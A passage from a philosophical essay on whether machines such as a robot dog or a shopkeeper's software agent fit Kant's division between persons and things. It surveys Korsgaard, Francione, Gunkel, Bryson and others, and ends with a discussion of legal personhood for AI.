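Behdadi and Munthe mention several models. Sven Nyholm has proposed that people and machines that work together share agency and responsibility. John Sullins compares robots to dogs that people breed and train for particular jobs. For more advanced machines, Behdadi and Munthe suggest a comparison with children, whom we treat as more responsible as they grow up. How far to include a machine would depend on how valuable its work is, what harm it might do, and how including it would affect people's relations with one another.

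They also describe a difficulty for their own proposal, which they call the demarcation problem. It may be hard to find a rule that excludes machines but includes all the human beings who ought to be included. For example, if we admitted only those who can explain their actions by appeal to principles, we might exclude some people with intellectual disabilities and admit a language model.

The proposal makes the discussion more practical, but the older questions remain. Whether a machine ought to take part in a practice depends largely on what the practice is for and whether the machine can do what the practice requires. Behdadi and Munthe allow for this, since they would still consider factors such as rationality and independence. Stenseke proposes a theory, in a thesis on moral machines, that connects accounts based on capacities with accounts based on practices, which seems a sensible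 direction.

The software agent can take part in the shop's record-keeping, since it can log each purchase with the facts it relied on. It could perhaps also take part in reviewing mistakes, if its later purchases change as a result. But it should not apologize to the parents. An apology expresses regret, so it has to come from the shopkeeper or the developers, who can feel regret.

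## Whether ethics rests on the division into persons and things

Kant's division into persons and things combines three claims: everything is a person or a thing, nothing is both, and which of the two something is explains what we owe it. If the shopkeeper's software agent cannot regret anything, it may seem natural to call the agent a thing and the shopkeeper a person. But each of the three claims has its own critics, and someone who values the division may not need to defend them all.

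### Korsgaard's third category

Korsgaard denies that everything is either a person or a thing. In *Personhood, Animals, and the Law* (2013), she observes that some of the hardest problems in ethics concern fetuses, animals, the environment and objects of great beauty. It seems wrong to call any of these a person, but also wrong to say that we should value them only as means.

She works out an alternative only for animals. We say that an oil change is good for a car because it helps the car function, and that riding the brakes is bad for it because it interferes with that. But people made the car for their own purposes, so what is good for it derives from what is good for them. What is good for a plant, such as water, doesn't derive from anyone's purposes. The same is true of an animal, which also perceives its surroundings as things to eat, flee from, mate with or look after. It therefore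 experiences its own condition as good or bad, at least in part.

On this account an animal's good is non-derivative and experienced, which Korsgaard calls having interests or a welfare. She thinks that people, too, have interests because they are animals, not because they are persons. A Kantian may answer that our rights rest on our autonomy, the capacity to choose our own way of life. Korsgaard accepts this for some rights but doubts that autonomy is the whole basis of our rights. Someone who wants the freedom to pray wants it partly because she cares about praying, not only because she cares about choosing. If we demand respect partly because we have a good of our own, consistency requires us to treat other animals as ends in themselves too. They would then have rights against human mistreatment even though they are not persons, since they cannot govern themselves by thoughts about what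 they ought to do.

Korsgaard responds to the objection that animals cannot have rights because rights depend on a reciprocal agreement, which animals cannot make. She argues that laws against murder protect foreign visitors, who took no part in making those laws, because the visitors share the interests that the laws protect. She admits that a state can require visitors to obey its laws in return, so the comparison with animals is not exact. But the example shows that people can have rights under an agreement they never joined.

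None of this shows that the hammer or the robot dog is a moral patient. Basl would dispute that what is good for a machine derives from human interests, but even if he is right, a hammer doesn't experience what is good for it. The robot dog seems a better candidate because its program sorts its surroundings into things to approach and things to avoid, but if it feels nothing, it doesn't experience any of them as welcome or unwelcome.

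Korsgaard says that the painting is more than a means but doesn't say what else it is, so it still has no category. Kant's idea of a thing combines two claims, that it has value only as a means and that nobody owes it anything. People who condemn Clara for burning the masterpiece reject the first claim but can still accept the second.

### Francione and Midgley

The American legal scholar Gary Francione, quoted in an essay in the magazine The Point, holds that animals are either persons, whose interests deserve equal consideration, or things, whose interests people may ignore for their own benefit, with "no third choice". He accuses Western culture of "moral schizophrenia" for treating some animals as family members and others as food.

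Francione and Korsgaard disagree partly about what "person" means. In *Moral Status*, DeGrazia and Joseph Millum cite Francione as an example of using the word for any being with full moral status. Korsgaard reserves it for beings that can have obligations. A cow could therefore be a person in Francione's sense but not in Korsgaard's.

But Francione has also argued that as long as animals are property, the law will nearly always put their owners' interests first. Korsgaard herself says that efforts to protect animals have had mixed success because the law classes them as property. The emperor's rules against cruelty left Gaius's slaves enslaved, and a third category might likewise make people feel better about animals whose interests are still always overridden. This is a good reason to ask what protection the category would guarantee, but it doesn't show that it would guarantee none.

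The philosopher Mary Midgley thought it crude to ask whether lambs are "people or things". People kept animals for milk, wool and transport, but she argues that domestication would probably have failed if they had viewed the animals as machines. The animals became tame by bonding with particular people and learning to understand their signals, which they could do because they were social themselves. So a horse could be useful to its rider and also have a personal relationship with him. The ancient philosopher Porphyry thought that we owe justice above all to the animals we use, such as the ox that ploughs.

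Midgley's argument does not apply to the robot dog. Engineers made it come when its owner calls so that she would become attached to it, and if it feels nothing, only she is attached. Although Francione and Korsgaard disagree about cows, they would therefore agree about the robot dog.

### Persons who are also things

People have bodies that have weight, can fall and respond to drugs, so in one sense every human person is also a thing. The philosopher Mark Schroeder argues in the abstract of *Persons as Things* that we often have to treat people as things in order to relate to them well as persons. He agrees that we deserve to be treated as persons and not merely as things, but he thinks philosophers inspired by Kant take this too far. He considers it a vice to relate to others purely as rational beings, both in ordinary life and in how philosophers read one another.

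Suppose a friend who has not slept for two nights accuses you of never having liked her. It would usually be kinder to attribute this to exhaustion and suggest that she go to bed than to treat it as a claim and answer it with evidence. You would be explaining her words by their cause, as you might explain a noise in an engine, but you would do it out of concern for her.

This doesn't refute Kant, because "thing" here means something acted on by causes, while in the division between persons and things it means something that people may own and use merely as a means. Your friend is a thing only in the first sense. Likewise, we can explain everything a chess program does by its code, but that alone can't show that we owe it nothing, since a complete science of the brain might one day explain our own behaviour too.

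A pacemaker is a harder case. In its box it is merchandise, but once a surgeon has implanted it, anyone who deliberately damages it commits an assault. It is now part of the patient's body but still has no claim of its own, because damaging it wrongs the patient. So we can't always tell from an object alone what we may do with it.

### Esposito on how people became things

The Italian philosopher Roberto Esposito makes a more serious charge in his book *Persons and Things*, arguing that the division has served to turn some human beings into things. In Roman law, "person" was a status that some human beings had and others lacked. Christian theology placed the division within each human being, between spirit and flesh, and philosophers such as Locke and Kant then tied personhood to moral agency. In each version, a human being could fail to qualify fully as a person. Esposito thinks that modern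 bioethics still excludes people in this way when it counts only healthy, self-determining adults as full persons.

He proposes to start instead from the living body, which he considers neither a person nor a thing. Nobody owns it, not even the person whose body it is, because in some sense it belongs to all of humanity. This is meant to keep bodies from being bought and sold, but its practical meaning is unclear. It may protect people less than one would expect, because if my body belongs partly to everyone, perhaps doctors may take my kidneys after my death without asking me.

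The history he describes is real. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* (2021) recounts that Aristotle called some people natural slaves because he thought they lacked foresight and the capacity to deliberate, and that eighteenth- and nineteenth-century defenders of slavery appealed to bogus theories of race. But an opponent of slavery could use the same division by arguing that slaves were persons and that nobody may own a person. The slaveholders' mistake was to deny that their slaves were persons, and someone who gave up the division would lose a simple way of saying so.

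Denying that somebody is a full person can also protect him. Courts do not hold a man with advanced dementia to a contract he signed yesterday, and treating him as fully responsible would be cruel, even if it were meant as respect. The denial becomes dangerous when people infer from his incapacity that his interests don't matter. That inference depends on the claim that the division between persons and things explains what we owe to others.

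### What calling something a person explains

We often argue as if we could first discover that something is a person and then infer how to treat it. Such an argument relies on what Korsgaard calls a "bridge-claim", which links a natural category, applied on the basis of experience, to a normative one, which implies how we should act. "Every human being is a moral person" is an example. She argues that if this claim states a fact, it isn't one that science could establish, and that if it means we ought to treat human beings as persons, then calling them persons does not explain why.

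Reason can explain why only some beings have obligations, but it doesn't follow that others owe respect to every being with reason. Korsgaard's solution, which she finds implicit in Kant, is that we cannot act rationally without claiming a certain standing for ourselves. She argues that we must also claim it for our animal nature, and so for other animals. On this view, the categories of person and thing start from a claim we make when we act, rather than from a division already present in the world.

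DeGrazia and Millum use examples to show that personhood can't explain everything we owe to others. They define a person as a being with a narrative identity, meaning one who understands herself as having a life story. Newborns lack this understanding but certainly have moral status. Wild birds lack it too, and if someone secretly beats one to death, the best explanation of why this is wrong is what it does to the bird, as with DeGrazia's tormented cat.

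They still think personhood makes a moral difference. In their view, comparable interests of all sentient beings count equally, but persons also have rights against being sacrificed for a greater total benefit. Animals with some awareness of themselves over time have weaker rights, and sentient beings without self-awareness have none.

### Gunkel's *Person, Thing, Robot*

Gunkel, in *Person, Thing, Robot* (2023), argues that robots fit neither the category of persons nor that of things, and that we should rethink the whole system of categories. Shimizu (2025), in the review *ロボットは人格か、モノか、それ以外か* ("Is a robot a person, a thing, or something else?"), writes that Gunkel presents the debate as a stalemate between critics, who say that robots are tools, and advocates, who say that some robots are or will become more than tools. Both sides assume that a robot must be a person or a thing.

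Gunkel opposes any attempt to sort robots in this way, repeating the doubts he shares with Coeckelbergh about which properties count and which beings have them. He adds that since the line doesn't exist in nature, the answer depends on who has the power to draw it.

Gunkel also considers treating robots as both persons and things. Roman slaves provide a precedent, since some managed money and did business although they were property. Some writers have suggested a similar status for robots. Gunkel objects that this would make it very hard to divide responsibility between robots and their owners when something goes wrong, and that we cannot detach the concept of slavery from its history. Smith (2023), in a review also called *Person, Thing, Robot*, quotes his warning that extending this model to other cultures "risks reproducing the injustices and injuries of colonialism".

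In the last chapter, Gunkel tries to "deconstruct" the division, meaning to unsettle the assumptions that make it look natural. He points to traditions that do without the division. The Plains Cree in Canada place all beings within a network of kinship, and in the African tradition of ubuntu, an individual becomes a person through relations with others. He then returns to the relational view that how we treat something comes before what it is. Smith, who admires the book, says its ending removes an obstacle to thought but doesn't offer a solution, and Gunkel himself calls the book a starting point for a journey.

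His examples do not show that robots fit neither category. People thank voice assistants such as Alexa, which is not how we usually treat things, but they also swear at printers, which are still things. If the robot dog feels nothing and cannot act morally, it fits the category of things quite well, and only its owner's behaviour is unusual. His doubts about sorting show that we may misclassify some machines, but a machine that is hard to classify may still belong in one of the existing categories.

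The comparison with other traditions is more useful because it shows that people can live well without dividing everything into persons and things. We therefore need an argument for the division and can't treat it as common sense. However, people whose tradition counts stones or tools as kin still have to decide what they owe to a machine that a company recently built to sell subscriptions.

Gunkel presents the relational view as a description of how moral judgements arise, and Shimizu finds that description convincing. But Shimizu argues that the phrase "moral status" normally implies that everyone ought to take a being into account, so people will read the view as a claim about what we ought to do. If Gunkel makes that claim, he again faces the charge of relativism. If he doesn't, his view is only a description, and it is compatible with the view that moral status depends on sentience.

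Shimizu gives the example of someone who wants to save a familiar robot instead of a stranger. We can describe why she is tempted without settling what she should do. He suggests that a relationship creates demands only on those who are in it, and that we should keep these separate from the demands of moral status, which apply to everybody. This seems right, and if so, her relationship with the robot doesn't change its moral status.

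### Dropping the idea of moral status

Some philosophers would stop asking about moral status. Benjamin Sachs argues in *The Status of Moral Status* (2011) that talk about moral status conveys nothing that we could not convey more clearly in other words. He thinks we should give up such talk whether or not moral status is a further fact about a being, beyond the facts on which we base it, and also if the talk only expresses an attitude.

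Oscar Horta, in *Why the Concept of Moral Status Should be Abandoned*, considers what people might mean by "moral status". If they mean only that a being's interests count, the phrase is trivial and confusing. If they mean that some beings' interests count for more than equal interests of others, the implications are hard to believe. Suppose people have a higher status than mice because cognitive capacities such as reasoning are so valuable. It would seem to follow that using these capacities matters more than our own well-being, and that we should spend our lives on hard puzzles even if they make us miserable.

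Horta also argues that ranking beings by their capacities makes "status monsters" possible. These are beings whose capacities exceed ours by so much that the interests of just one would outweigh everyone else's combined. The name recalls Robert Nozick's "utility monster", which gets so much more pleasure from resources than anyone else does that a utilitarian would have to give it everything. A machine with an enormous intellect and a little sentience might be a status monster, in which case relieving its mild boredom would matter more than preventing a famine.

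Sachs wants us to say directly what we ought to do and why. Horta's criticisms fit well with the principle of equal consideration, under which equal interests count equally, whoever has them. A machine's boredom would then count as much as the same amount of boredom in a child.

DeGrazia and Millum reply that the concept is convenient, because "dogs have moral status" is shorter than saying that we have obligations about how we treat dogs, based on the dogs' interests. They add that it captures the general idea that a being matters in itself. The phrase is worth keeping if people use it carefully, but Sachs and Horta have a point that it misleads by encouraging people to look for a single rank from which all our obligations follow.

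Without the phrase "moral status", we can still ask whether anything is good or bad for a robot dog, and whether that gives us a reason to treat it differently. It becomes harder to argue that the robot dog has no moral status because it isn't a person, since nobody would accept that nothing can be bad for a being merely because it isn't a person.

### What the division protects

A defender of the division can say that its critics overlook its purpose, which is to limit what may be done to persons for the benefit of others. If ethics only weighs interests against each other, a large enough benefit to others could justify almost anything. Suppose that researchers could cure a painful disease by secretly infecting ten healthy people. A Kantian would object no matter how many patients would benefit, because the ten are persons and the researchers would be using them merely as means.

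The boundary of this prohibition is hard to draw. In *How to Treat Persons*, Samuel Kerstein defends Kant's formula against the charge that it is "hopelessly vague", and uses his account of what it is to treat people merely as means when he discusses medical research and the allocation of scarce resources. He finds some implications of Kant's own version implausible, so he doesn't defend it in every detail. Anyone who wants to replace the division should be able to say what would protect the ten people instead.

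The division also keeps responsibility with people. If only persons can answer for what they do, the developers who left out a check for recalled food cannot shift the blame to their program. The division makes everyday tasks manageable too, because people can cook a meal without having to consider what they owe to each pan.

These are strong reasons to treat persons specially, but none requires everything else to be a mere thing. We can refuse to infect the ten people, hold the developers responsible and use the pans as we like, and still believe that a cow has claims of her own. The defence therefore supports a line around persons and is compatible with Korsgaard's further line around animals.

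### Bryson, Birhane and van Dijk

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson thinks we should make sure that machines remain things. In a 2010 essay, "Robots Should Be Slaves", she argued that people own robots and determine their goals, directly or indirectly, and should remain responsible for what the robots do. By "slaves" she meant servants that people own. She worried that treating machines as human would lead people to neglect one another. She recommended giving robots mass-produced bodies and backing them up constantly, so that nobody in a burning building would hesitate over whether to save a robot or a human being.

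In later work, she argued that the moral status of machines is for us to decide, because we design both machines and our systems of ethics. She concluded that since we can choose what to build, we ought to build only machines to which we owe nothing. This advice is sensible even for people who disagree about what gives a being moral status. If a machine without desires or feelings can fill shelves equally well, the makers of the software agent can build that instead and avoid a conflict between the agent's good and the shopkeeper's.

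Bryson gives us good reasons to avoid creating new moral patients, but a design policy can't ensure that a suffering machine would have no claims. We might build a sentient machine by accident, since nobody knows exactly what sentience requires, and companies profit when customers believe that a machine cares about them. If someone did build a machine that could suffer, the fact that they should not have built it would not remove any claims it had, just as a child whose parents should not have had it still has every claim that other children have.

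Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk go further in "Robot Rights? Let's Talk about Human Welfare Instead" (2020). They deny that robots are the kind of beings to which anyone could grant or refuse rights. On their view, human life is embodied and social, and robots are artifacts that play a part in it. They also argue that the debate about robot rights draws attention away from the harm such systems do to people now, especially the least powerful. Their examples include bias, loss of privacy, and the exploitation of workers whose hidden labour makes machines look intelligent.

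People who worry about whether a chatbot minds being switched off, but ignore the badly paid workers who labelled its training data, can be criticised for how they direct their attention. That criticism would apply even if the chatbot did mind. It is also unclear how much attention the debate takes from these workers. A few philosophers writing about robots probably do less to hide them than the companies that advertise their products as fully automatic. The criticism applies most clearly when a company discusses its machine's feelings to avoid questions about its staff.

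### Legal persons that are not moral persons

Courts and legislatures have long recognized nonhuman persons such as corporations, which shareholders can dissolve without killing anyone. A slave, though human, could lack full legal personhood. Shimizu quotes the legal scholar Ngaire Naffine, who describes legal personality as a formal and neutral device that enables an entity to have rights and duties.

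New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, as part of a settlement with the Māori people of the river. The law describes the river as a living whole that reaches from the mountains to the sea, and two people act on its behalf, one chosen by the Māori groups with interests in it and one by the government. Many Māori regard the river as an ancestor, so the law matches what they already believed. The legal status works in court whether or not the river has a good of its own, and someone who thinks it has none can still support the law as a way to respect the people who live with the river and to protect the water.

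An AI system could therefore become a legal person without anyone first deciding whether it feels or understands anything. Shimizu reports Shawn Bayern's argument that company law in some places may already allow an AI system to run a limited liability company. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, so that they could be liable for the damage they cause. In 2020 the Parliament said AI systems did not need legal personality. Both positions concerned who should pay for damage, and neither implied anything about whether people could wrong a robot.

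Bryson and two legal scholars, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, argued in 2017 that such a status would be open to abuse. People could use an artificial person as a shield against liability, and those it harmed might have nobody worth suing. If the shopkeeper's agent were legally responsible for the contaminated formula but owned nothing, the parents of the sick babies would get no compensation. Lawmakers could require the agent to carry insurance, but they could just as well require the shopkeeper to carry it.

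Several American states have moved to rule out legal personhood for artificial intelligence. Idaho passed a law denying it in 2022, and Utah in 2024. Both laws also deny personhood to animals, yet both states still punish cruelty to animals. These laws therefore don't show that nobody owes anything to an AI system, because the same inference would mean that a dog has no claim against someone who tortures it.

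A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would deny AI systems legal personhood, hold people responsible for the harm these systems cause, and declare the systems non-sentient. Legislators can decide who pays for damage and who may own a house, and there are good reasons to reserve both liability and ownership for humans. But they can't decide by vote whether a machine feels anything. Similarly, a Roman ruling that a blow to a slave wronged only the master could not make the blow painless.
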